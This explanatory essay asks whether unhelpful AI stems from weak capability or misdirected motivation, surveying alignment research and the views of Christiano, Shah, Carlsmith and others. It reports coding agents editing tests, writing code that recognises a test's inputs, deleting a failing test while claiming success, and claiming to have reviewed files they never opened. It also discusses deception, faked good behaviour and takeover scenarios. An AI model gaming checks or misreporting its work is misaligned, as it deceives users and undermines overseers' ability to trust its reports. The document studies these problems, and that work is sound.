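# Capability and motivation as causes of unhelpful AI

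## What it means for an AI to be unable or unwilling to help

An AI system can fail to help its user for two broad reasons, capability and motivation. In a capability failure, the system could not have done what the user wanted, while in a motivation failure it could have, but its behaviour was directed at something else. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about which kind of failure is harder to prevent and, to some extent, about whether anyone can tell them apart.

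A programming example shows the difficulty. A user's program counts the working days between two dates but wrongly includes public holidays. A test (a short piece of code that compares the program's result with the right answer) runs the program on a Monday-to-Friday week with one holiday. The test checks for 4, but the program returns 5. The user asks a coding assistant (an AI system that can read and change files) to fix the program so that the test passes. The assistant leaves the program alone and changes the 4 in the test to a 5, so the test passes.

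In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for standard programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of the tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short puzzles. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark whose test files are deliberately easy to edit, recorded two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, engaging in explicit reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The newest models may be much better. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest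 models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Four ways to arrive at the same edited test

The assistant may have misread the request. Some firms work through public holidays, and an assistant that assumed this firm did would have taken the 4 for a typing error and corrected it. Its only mistake would have been about the firm. Misreadings are common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions in which a developer corrected or pushed back against an agent. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left an important gap in the request. For instance, a developer asked for "pagination", meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page.

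Even if the assistant could not repair the program, it could still have reported that it could not find the bug, so inability explains less of its behavior than it may seem to. Zhong and colleagues let models flag a task for human attention and stop. On software tasks whose tests contradicted each other, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, so the model was evidently able to stop. Inability may still trigger the cheating. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put models in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly all of them looked for it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems.

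A less comfortable possibility is that the assistant understood the request and could have fixed the program, but tried only to make the test pass. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session that comes close to this. An agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, the working text that a model writes before it answers, but told the user in its summary, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted. The agent had the information it needed to report the deletion, but it had also failed to convert the test, so the case mixes the two explanations, inability and unwillingness.

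Finally, the assistant may have been willing and able to help but slipped. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates slips from inability with a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. If the model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, it cannot do those four. If it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, it can do nine tasks, but the user cannot rely on it for any of them. Slips also differ from fabrications. The grading rules in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* treat a false claim as an error if the agent had some basis for it, such as a log it misread, and as a fabrication if the record contains no source for it.

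The changed file on the disk is the same in all four histories. Even with whole conversations to work from, Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 27% of their episodes. The figure was close to half for episodes where the complaint was faulty code or a false report of success. Two human experts independently labelled a sample of the episodes and agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

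### What "can" and "trying" mean for a machine

Capability is what a system can do at its best. A single attempt is a poor measure of it because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) therefore distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a right answer on one attempt, from capability, which is whether the model can produce a right answer at all. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An assistant that fixes the holiday bug one time in twenty has about a 40% chance of fixing it at least once in ten attempts. A user who asks only once will usually see it fail and may conclude that it can't fix the bug.

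The minimum *p* at which a model counts as able to do a task is a matter of choice. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* sets the threshold between one success in a hundred and one in a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is stricter and requires a success rate above zero by a fixed margin, to rule out lucky guesses. Inability is harder to establish, because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true success rate slightly above 2%.

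Counting successes also leaves out what the model was doing when it succeeded or failed. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". On their account, a model is trying to do something when aiming at it is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't require the model to have feelings or a will, and it doesn't require settling whether the model is an agent. They suggest checking whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which happens to be right. It would still answer 57 if the 23 were changed to 24, so it was not trying to add.

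The same check shows what "trying" means in the case of the edited test. Suppose the user removes the holiday from the test but still asks for a program that skips holidays. An assistant that aims to produce a working program will still correct the program, while one that aims to pass the test will stop because the test already passes.

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that trying lead reliably to success under *some* set of conditions, so a model can have an ability that it does not show under ordinary prompting. Getting the model to show it, through better prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Capability and motivation are hard to test separately, because finding out what a model can do requires knowing that it was trying, and finding out whether it was trying requires ruling out that it was unable to succeed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation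 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that attributing goals to a system helps to explain and predict its behaviour, but that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. Separating the two takes experiments designed for that purpose.

Motivation, in the same thin sense, is what a system's behaviour is directed at, whatever its level of ability. Alignment researchers call a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. A motivational failure need not involve a competing aim. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and scores a model against what it could have achieved by using its abilities in full. The models tested could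 estimate a block's height from repeated noisy measurements, but all of them took fewer measurements when the estimate was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead with a single measurement.

Those were early-2025 models on a toy task, but newer agents show the same pattern. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 current agents to review collections of documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. These agents can clearly open a file. They may be unable to keep track of a long list of files, but that would not excuse an agent for claiming to have covered everything.

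Understanding what a user wants is a capability, though a failure to understand can look like a lack of motivation, since people who take a request too literally are often being difficult. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, point out that every request leaves things unsaid, and that a competent listener fills them in from context or asks. They cite an old joke in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. They want to measure how often AI systems behave like the genie of folklore, who grants a wish in a way the wisher regrets. They distinguish this from plain failure, such as delivering the second quarter's figures when the user asked for the third's. But genie-like behavior can have two causes, which need separating here. A system may be unable to work out what the user wants,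 or it may work it out and not act on it.

### Where abilities and aims come from

Pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. A model probably gains most of its raw ability at this stage, including much of its ability to interpret requests, since predicting human writing well requires some grasp of what the writers meant. It is less clear that the model also gains anything worth calling an aim, because the collection includes programmers who fix bugs and others who fudge tests, and training rewards the model for imitating both.

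The next stage is training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of responses and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. This can give the model a general tendency to be helpful, along with a tendency to produce whatever looks helpful to the people comparing. Scores can also instil habits that nobody chose and that don't come from a lack of ability. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how several versions of ChatGPT came to bring up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, to encourage a "nerdy" persona, and it happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting text to train further models.

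Reinforcement learning on graded tasks usually improves coding assistants more than other training does. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes whatever the model did more likely if the check succeeds. In coding, the check is often a set of tests, which code can pass without working properly. If a model edits a test and the grader doesn't detect it, training makes the model more likely to edit tests again. Similarly, Anthropic found while training Mythos 5.1 that some practice environments inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related reward hacking spread to environments outside the training set. Gui interprets models' search for leaked answers as a shortcut learned in this way, rather than a sign of intelligence. That is plausible, but Gui's experiment shows only what finished models do, so how they learned to do it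 is an inference.

Training on graded tasks also changes what models can do, though how much is disputed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* raises the question of whether such training adds skills or mostly makes existing ones more dependable. A model that improves from one success in a hundred attempts to ninety has become much more accurate but, on the looser definition above, has gained little capability. Either way, one stage of training can change both a model's abilities and its aims, which is one reason they are hard to distinguish afterwards.

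### Why the diagnosis matters

If the assistant could not find the holiday bug, its developer should give it more resources, such as documentation for the calendar code, a debugging tool, or a larger underlying model. If it misread the request, asking the user a question might have been enough, and if it made a slip, a second attempt might have fixed it. None of these remedies would help with an assistant that aims to pass tests. Its developer has to change what training rewards, as Anthropic did when it removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

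Making that assistant more capable may make matters worse. Zhong and colleagues tried making the test files read-only, which stops a model from changing a 4 to a 5. But the model can still write a program that recognises the test's dates and returns 4 only for them, or one that returns a special object that counts as equal to any number. These tricks take more skill than editing the test, and a user is less likely to spot them. Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, while the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. The opposite misdiagnosis leads a developer to penalise test edits in an assistant that cannot fix the program. The assistant will then leave the test alone but still be unable to fix the program.

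Researchers disagree about whether motivation or capability is the greater difficulty. Some think the central problem is getting an AI to try to help, and that much of the rest will follow from ordinary progress in ability. A closely related claim is that an AI can understand what people want and not act on it, so better understanding alone would not be enough. Others think capability is the main difficulty, because an AI that is trying to help can still do great damage through poor judgement or a poor grasp of what people value. Some researchers think the dispute is too vague to settle until someone defines alignment formally, because "trying to help" has no exact meaning that a developer could train for or check.

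## The view that motivation is the main difficulty

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it tries to do what the operator wants. The alignment problem is then to build powerful AI systems that try to help their operators. Working out what would help is a separate task, and an aligned AI can fail at it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

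### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano's model of an aligned AI is a human assistant who is doing their best for H. This assistant may misunderstand an instruction, guess wrongly what H wants that day, or know too little about the world to foresee a side effect. They may also foresee a side effect without realising that H would mind, or try to build an aligned AI and build an unaligned one by mistake. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned despite these mistakes. Learning more about H would make them better at the job but no more aligned. By this standard, the coding assistant that changed a 4 to a 5 because it thought the firm worked through public holidays was aligned, and the one that only wanted the test to pass was not.

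Christiano explains the definition with an example. H prefers oranges, but A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading, A's aim is "whatever H wants", so the claim is true even though A is buying the wrong fruit. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to oranges, so the claim is false. Christiano intends the de dicto reading. He thought the de re reading was defensible but liked it less, because it brings in problems that he considered less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

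An assistant that aims at whatever H wants also has a reason to find out what that is. Before leaving for the shop, A should consider how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is about what H wants, and how annoying a question would be. It can get this wrong too, and fail to ask when it should have.

Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise", though he expected it to correspond to a more precise concept. One difficulty is the word "trying". Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer what an AI is trying to do from the objective that its training optimised. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not generally try to maximise it.

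Christiano found the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome. People often want things that they would reject if they knew more, and he later explained that he meant some idealised kind of wanting. In his view, a helper who fails to mention a fact that would completely change H's mind has made a mistake about what H wants. He did not say exactly how far to idealise, and he treated clarifying the phrase as part of the alignment problem. The boundary is therefore less clear than it first appears, because researchers can leave it to the AI to discover that H likes oranges but still have to decide what would make that discovery correct.

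### Two ways to divide the problem

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, responded to the definition by contrasting two ways to divide the work. In the definition-optimization split, researchers first define the behaviour they want, for instance with a utility function that scores every outcome, and then build a system that achieves it. In the motivation-competence split, they first build an AI that is trying to help and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah preferred the motivation-competence split, partly because the other had a poor track record. Researchers had spent years modelling AI systems as maximisers of expected utility, with many negative results and few positive ones. That was a fair reason to look elsewhere, but Shah admitted that hardly anyone had yet tried the alternative, so it had no track record.

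He also liked that the motivation-competence split allows for people to interact with the AI while it works. If researchers must define the wanted behaviour in advance, they can't easily account for an assistant that stops to ask about the fruit. Shah later pointed to assistance games as a formal version of an aligned AI in a toy setting. In an assistance game, the AI's score depends on how well it satisfies a person's goals, but it starts out unsure what they are. It assigns a probability to each possible goal and revises them as it watches the person and asks questions.

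Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that H wants apples and a 30% chance that H wants oranges. The right fruit is worth 1, the wrong fruit is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts *c*. Buying apples straight away is worth 0.7 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − *c*, so A should ask whenever *c* is below 0.3. If A were 95% sure that H wants apples, it should ask only when *c* is below 0.05. When A asks follows from its aim and its uncertainty, so nobody has to give it a separate rule.

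The toy setting makes the large assumptions that H has a fixed set of goals and knows them, and it requires the designer to give A a list of candidate goals. If oranges are not on the list, A will never learn to buy them. Shah hoped that an AI with the right motive would ask and learn in the same way without such assumptions. However, an assistance game still begins with a defined score, even if the AI has to discover what earns it. Interaction is therefore also possible within the definition-optimization split, so this part of Shah's case is weaker than it seems.

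His argument from human beings is simpler. Shah could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, or who could carry it out. Humans therefore show that the motivation half of the problem has a solution, but not that training will produce helpful motivation in an AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a messy mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward during training.

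The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), finds this less worrying than they do. Models learn early, from human writing, what honesty and helpfulness are, so training can build on those concepts. Evolution couldn't do this, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for it to attach a desire to. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of AI systems are alien and will stay that way. Human good behaviour also depends partly on circumstances. In a talk a few weeks earlier, Carlsmith (2025) gave the example of an office worker who could embezzle money. The employer relies on security measures and laws as well as the worker's saintliness.

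Shah also expected safety to degrade more gradually under the motivation-competence split. His worry about definitions comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops reflecting what people care about once someone optimises for it. If a definition is slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser may push towards the outcomes where the error matters most. A slightly wrong motive may do less damage. An AI that is mostly willing to accept correction might help its operators find and fix its remaining faults, so its motives might gradually improve. Shah was optimistic about this but said a lot depends on what "slightly worse" means.

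Carlsmith gives the idea a fuller defence. He grants that if an AI pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, its goals have to be almost exactly right. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build such a system. He would rather have an AI that checks whether each available action follows the instructions. Many different motives, including odd ones, could produce this safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets. Image classifiers are a precedent, because they are reliable enough for many real uses even though they can be fooled by doctored pictures that would not trouble a person.

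Even if a small flaw in an AI's motives does only a little harm, this defence has a gap, because developers can't adjust motives directly and a small change in training may produce a large change in them. Shah himself told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that a model could become much more "evil" from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training (the training that follows the initial stage of text prediction) can have big effects on its tendencies. He therefore wants developers to check a model's tendencies before each release if their case for its safety depends on them.

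Shah conceded that his preferred split is informal, whereas the other can draw on the mathematics of expected utility. He also expected many researchers to reply that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximiser, in which case the old problems return. The usual argument for this is that an agent without consistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Shah did not find this compelling, and neither does Carlsmith, who replies that the size of such losses matters. Charisma and energy seem to contribute far more to a person's success than immunity to such trades. Other researchers object to the split itself. Vanessa Kosoy thinks intent alignment is too ill-defined to rely on, and Wei Dai doubts that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated.

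### Why misdirected AI might be the urgent part

Shah's main reason for the split was that it puts the urgent difficulty in one place. An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction than an AI that is trying to do something else. Christiano's case that misdirected AI is an urgent risk has four steps:

1. If people built advanced AI with their current understanding, there is a good chance that it would not be trying to do what they wanted, and that its aims would overlap too little with theirs for the future to be worth much.
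2. If the AI were competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future.
3. People may not gain a much better understanding before they are able to build such an AI.
4. They may then build it anyway.

Christiano said that each step needs further argument. All four have to hold, but someone can be unsure about each one and still take the risk seriously. If each had a 60% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all four would be about 13%. In the interview with Filan, Christiano estimated that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

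He also explained there why he thinks competent AI would get its way. One bad employee is a nuisance, but Christiano imagines an economy in which machines do nearly all the important thinking, so that there are ten bad employees for every human being. People would struggle to take the work back, partly because nothing else could do it as efficiently and partly because the systems could stop them. Their loss of control might not look dramatic. He compares humanity to a very rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens and the person can't work out whom to hold accountable.

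Shah now doubts the step about current understanding more than many of his colleagues do. He told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that he has seen no convincing argument that it is the default outcome. At the time of the interview, developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. Shah thought this was more likely to teach a model to seek short-term reward than to give it the long-term goals that would make seizing power worthwhile. His view rests partly on how developers trained models in 2025, and training on much longer tasks would weaken it.

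Google DeepMind's plans for AGI safety nevertheless give priority to motives over errors. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it misalignment when an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the AI did not know its outputs would cause harm. An AI running a power grid would be making a mistake if it burned out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misalignment or deliberate misuse, since ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. They therefore leave mistakes out of the plan, apart from a few suggestions such as deploying systems in stages and keeping them away from situations with extreme stakes.

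Their evidence is that the same practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit that this is partly because they define "severe" very strictly. This record may not carry over to AI, because copies of one model could all make the same mistake at once, whereas human operators make different mistakes at different times. Shah and colleagues also use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model that training has taught to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. Christiano might in some cases regard this as an honest error. Counting such errors as misalignment makes it easier to conclude that misalignment is the larger danger.

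Even if motivation is the urgent problem, it isn't a simple one. Christiano's talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019) divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects, and it places the extra technical burden of safety under alignment, not competence. Commenting on the talk, Shah hoped that a well-motivated AI would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so that lapses in its abilities would matter less. But the AI would still have to stay well-motivated in unfamiliar conditions, and he accepted that this might take techniques such as adversarial training, which trains a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. Shah had complained that the definition-optimization split leaves researchers with a robustness problem as well as a specification problem, but his own split also leaves a robustness problem, within the motivation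 half. Dai objects that some problems in the competence half, such as helping people to understand their own values, are just as urgent.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Carlsmith's August 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives a different reason to worry about motives first. It argues that developers may at some point have to rely on an AI to turn down a real opportunity to seize power. They can't test beforehand whether it will, because a realistic test would give it that opportunity. They have to train and test the AI in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, they may not get another try. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He notes that people sometimes manage such things, as when someone is confident that a close friend would not kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance.

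Several things make it hard to give an AI safe motivations. Developers may be unable to judge whether complicated work is any good, and if they reward the AI for lies they can't detect, they may teach it to lie. They cannot yet stage every situation they want to test. The AI may also be working against them, and they have little insight into how it reaches its decisions. Carlsmith divides the task into four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, and then make sure it isn't faking good behaviour to mislead them. Next they develop a science of how its behaviour carries over to dangerous situations. Finally, they write instructions that rule out going rogue. Carlsmith thinks this last step may be comparatively easy, since most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage.

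Getting useful work out of an AI raises many of the same problems, but Carlsmith observes that once safety is secure, there is usually more room to fail and try again. A developer whose AI fails to cure a disease, for example, can improve it and ask again. This is probably a better argument for putting motivation first than the claim that honest mistakes are small. But it doesn't cover every failure of competence. Shah had allowed for one exception in 2018, an aligned AI that builds an unaligned successor by mistake. Carlsmith wants to use AI labour to help make each new generation of AI safe, so this mistake could happen in a central part of his plan.

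Christiano's assistant wants to do whatever H wants, whereas Carlsmith would settle for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, even if its reasons would look very strange to a person. He would also limit its opportunities to go rogue, as well as shape its motives. But some useful tasks will conflict with the refusal. An AI instructed to make a lot of money without breaking the law will sometimes find that breaking the law would make more money, and its respect for the legal limit has to outweigh that incentive every time it matters. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this can work, but he thinks relying on it in AI systems smarter than humans is extremely dangerous.

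### What people now mean by "alignment"

Christiano's definition never became the only one. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that helped to introduce the term, also used "alignment" for the whole task of building advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. Christiano objected that this might include anything that makes an AI better at predicting the world. The word's meaning shifted again with language models. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* recounts how developers used alignment techniques to turn text predictors into products that act as if they want to follow instructions. Researchers began to use the word for getting models to do what people want, which is different from getting them to want to do it. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) complained in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that the lack of a shared understanding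 of the term was holding back progress.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals called "AI alignment". Under "task reliability", an AI is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen harmful trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is misaligned under task reliability but not under takeover avoidance.

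In the task-reliability sense of "alignment", every failure of capability is also a failure of alignment, so the word can't be used to ask which of the two is the greater difficulty. Christiano's narrow sense allows the question but can seem to answer it in advance, because calling only the motivation half of the problem "alignment" makes capability sound secondary. Dai raised this complaint in 2018. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most, and said he should not have written that the problems he left out were less urgent.

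The choice of meaning can also affect what researchers do. Jha and colleagues separate harms from incompetence, such as a model repeating misinformation, from harms from misdirected competence, such as a takeover. Someone who worries about incompetence will welcome any method that makes models state fewer falsehoods, but someone who worries about takeover may object that it makes models more capable without improving their aims, and that a better grasp of the facts could help a misaligned model evade oversight. Jha and colleagues don't measure how often this trade-off occurs, but they propose it as a question for experiments.

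## The claim that an AI can understand what we want and not act on it

A, the assistant who bought apples for H, did not know that H preferred oranges. But A could have known this and still bought apples, perhaps because the greengrocer paid A a commission on them. Telling A more about H's tastes would then not have helped. Many researchers who think motivation is the main difficulty believe that an advanced AI could likewise know what people want and not act on it. The title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), became a slogan for this idea, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." In this debate, to "care" about a wish just means to have a goal that includes it.

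### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI chooses its actions by the goals that its makers or its training gave it.
2. What it learns about human wishes becomes part of its picture of the world, which it uses to predict what its actions will lead to.
3. Learning that people want something does not by itself make that thing one of the AI's goals.
4. So an AI can know exactly what people want and not act on it, unless something else has made their wishes part of its goals.

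Decision theory also separates an agent's picture of the world from its goals. An ideal agent rates an action *a* by adding up P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over every possible outcome *o*. P is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is how much the outcome counts towards the agent's goals. Learning what people want changes P but not U.

Suppose U is 1 if A earns the commission and 0 otherwise. A will buy apples whether it thinks there is a 30% chance that H wants oranges or is certain that H does. Knowing what H wants can still affect what A does, because it can help A deceive H. If H would dismiss an assistant who bought the wrong fruit on purpose, A has a reason to lie and say that the shop had run out of oranges.

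MIRI's technical agenda gives the example of human beings, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraception. The general principle is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom sets out in *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

The conclusion rules out relying on understanding alone to make an AI helpful, but it gives no reason to think that a helpful AI is unlikely. One reader complained that the "doesn't" in Bensinger's slogan should be "might not". Bensinger had separate reasons for expecting trouble. Far more people were working on making AI intelligent than on making it safe, and intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, whereas benevolence is useful for very few. He also thought it easier to reward a machine for becoming cleverer than for giving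 better answers to ethical dilemmas. These claims about research and training could be false even if all three premises are true.

An obvious response is that if an AI is clever enough to know what its makers mean, they should be able to program it to do that. Bensinger replied that the makers have to put this instruction into an early version of the AI, which is not yet clever enough to understand it. They would need to spell out criteria for "what we mean", and the AI would keep any mistake in those criteria as it became more intelligent. By the time it could point out the mistake, it would have no reason to fix it. This was a good reply in 2013, but it assumes that AI systems become powerful before they understand ordinary language well.

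### How much a goal has to contain

People often cite an older essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), as if it made the same argument. It describes someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. If the pump resets time 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the user will see tails 99 times out of 100.

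The pump doesn't understand English, so the user tells it to favour outcomes in which the mother is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, but it steers away from futures in which anyone presses it, in this case by dropping a burning beam on the user. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

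Each patch leaves something out, because the user also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind and, to some extent, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all of the user's criteria for judging outcomes.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that it is about how complicated human values are and does not feature an AI. In a comment later that year, he wrote that an enormously powerful system needs a certain number of bits (yes-or-no answers) in its goals to deliver what people want. He guessed a few tens of thousands, but was confident only that the number is between a hundred and a billion. He does not claim in the essay that putting those bits into the system's goals is hard, and its argument is compatible with people typing them in by hand.

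The two arguments therefore support each other, but either could be wrong while the other is right. According to the wishes essay, a lot of information has to get into U. According to the knowing-but-not-caring argument, it won't get there just because the AI has it in P. Someone could accept the second argument but doubt the first, since a goal might be able to refer to what the AI already knows about people's wishes, which could take much less information than describing those wishes in full.

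### Would a clever machine make such a stupid mistake?

The scenarios that critics find hardest to believe come from this period. In one, a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In another, an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that the second AI is supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker has presented a similar objection to a much wider audience.

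This version of the objection is easy to answer with the knowing-but-not-caring argument. The AI can tell the two kinds of face apart, but its goal counts both.

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) gives a version that is harder to answer. Loosemore argued that any advanced AI would know its own reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts would have imprecise boundaries, its probabilities could be wrong, and it would have to cut its searches short to save time. If it planned to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and its programmers told it that the plan resulted from a design error, going ahead would mean treating its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought a superintelligence could not tolerate this contradiction and would redesign itself so that many weak constraints together determined its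 behavior, as he believed they do in the human brain.

Loosemore denies the third premise. He thinks an AI that learns people object to its plan has evidence that its reasoning went wrong somewhere, and that this should change what it aims at. His alternative design also has no single goal that could go wrong in the way the scenarios require.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, denies that there is any contradiction in an AI understanding what we want and not acting on it. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario listens to its programmers' protest and learns that they regard its goal as a mistake, but nobody programmed it to want what they want. The programmers made the design error, and the AI need not have any false beliefs. This reply seems right for a machine with a fixed, hand-written goal, which can pursue that goal without reasoning badly.

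The claim is weaker if the goal consists of ordinary words that the AI has to interpret. Loosemore asked why a machine would misread "make humans happy" when it interprets everything else so well, including its opponents' plans. A system that uses the same understanding for its instructions as for the rest of the world probably won't make that error. But something still has to make it act on its interpretation, which is the subject of the third premise.

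Loosemore also defended a checking routine that would compare each plan with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. The answer depends on how the rule works. If the AI is told to maximise approval, it has a reason to manufacture that approval, but if it must ask before every action, rewiring the programmers without asking breaks the rule.

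The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes the orthogonality thesis and the clean separation of goals from knowledge in the first two premises. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone can insert goals. She writes that human intelligence is closely tied to people's values, sense of self and culture. She thinks a generally intelligent AI would probably have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

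Mitchell's view fits the way developers make language models better than the older view does, since the same training can change both what a model can do and what it aims at. But her evidence comes from humans, and it doesn't show that other kinds of intelligence are impossible. Even if she is right, an AI could understand people and still not help them. People who grow up in the same culture understand one another quite well, and some of them still commit fraud. If an AI's goals develop along with its intelligence, its makers may find those goals even harder to choose.

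### What language models changed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that the usually sensible answers OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to ethical questions counted against some of MIRI's older warnings. He accepted the distinction between understanding human values and caring about them, and he stressed that MIRI had never predicted that AI would fail to understand them. But he thought MIRI's writers had expected two separate tasks to be hard: producing a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to maximise it. He thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards the first, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good.

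Barnett cared that the model answers questions about people's values. An AI that only understood those values could stay silent or lie about them, and then nobody could use its knowledge to rank outcomes.

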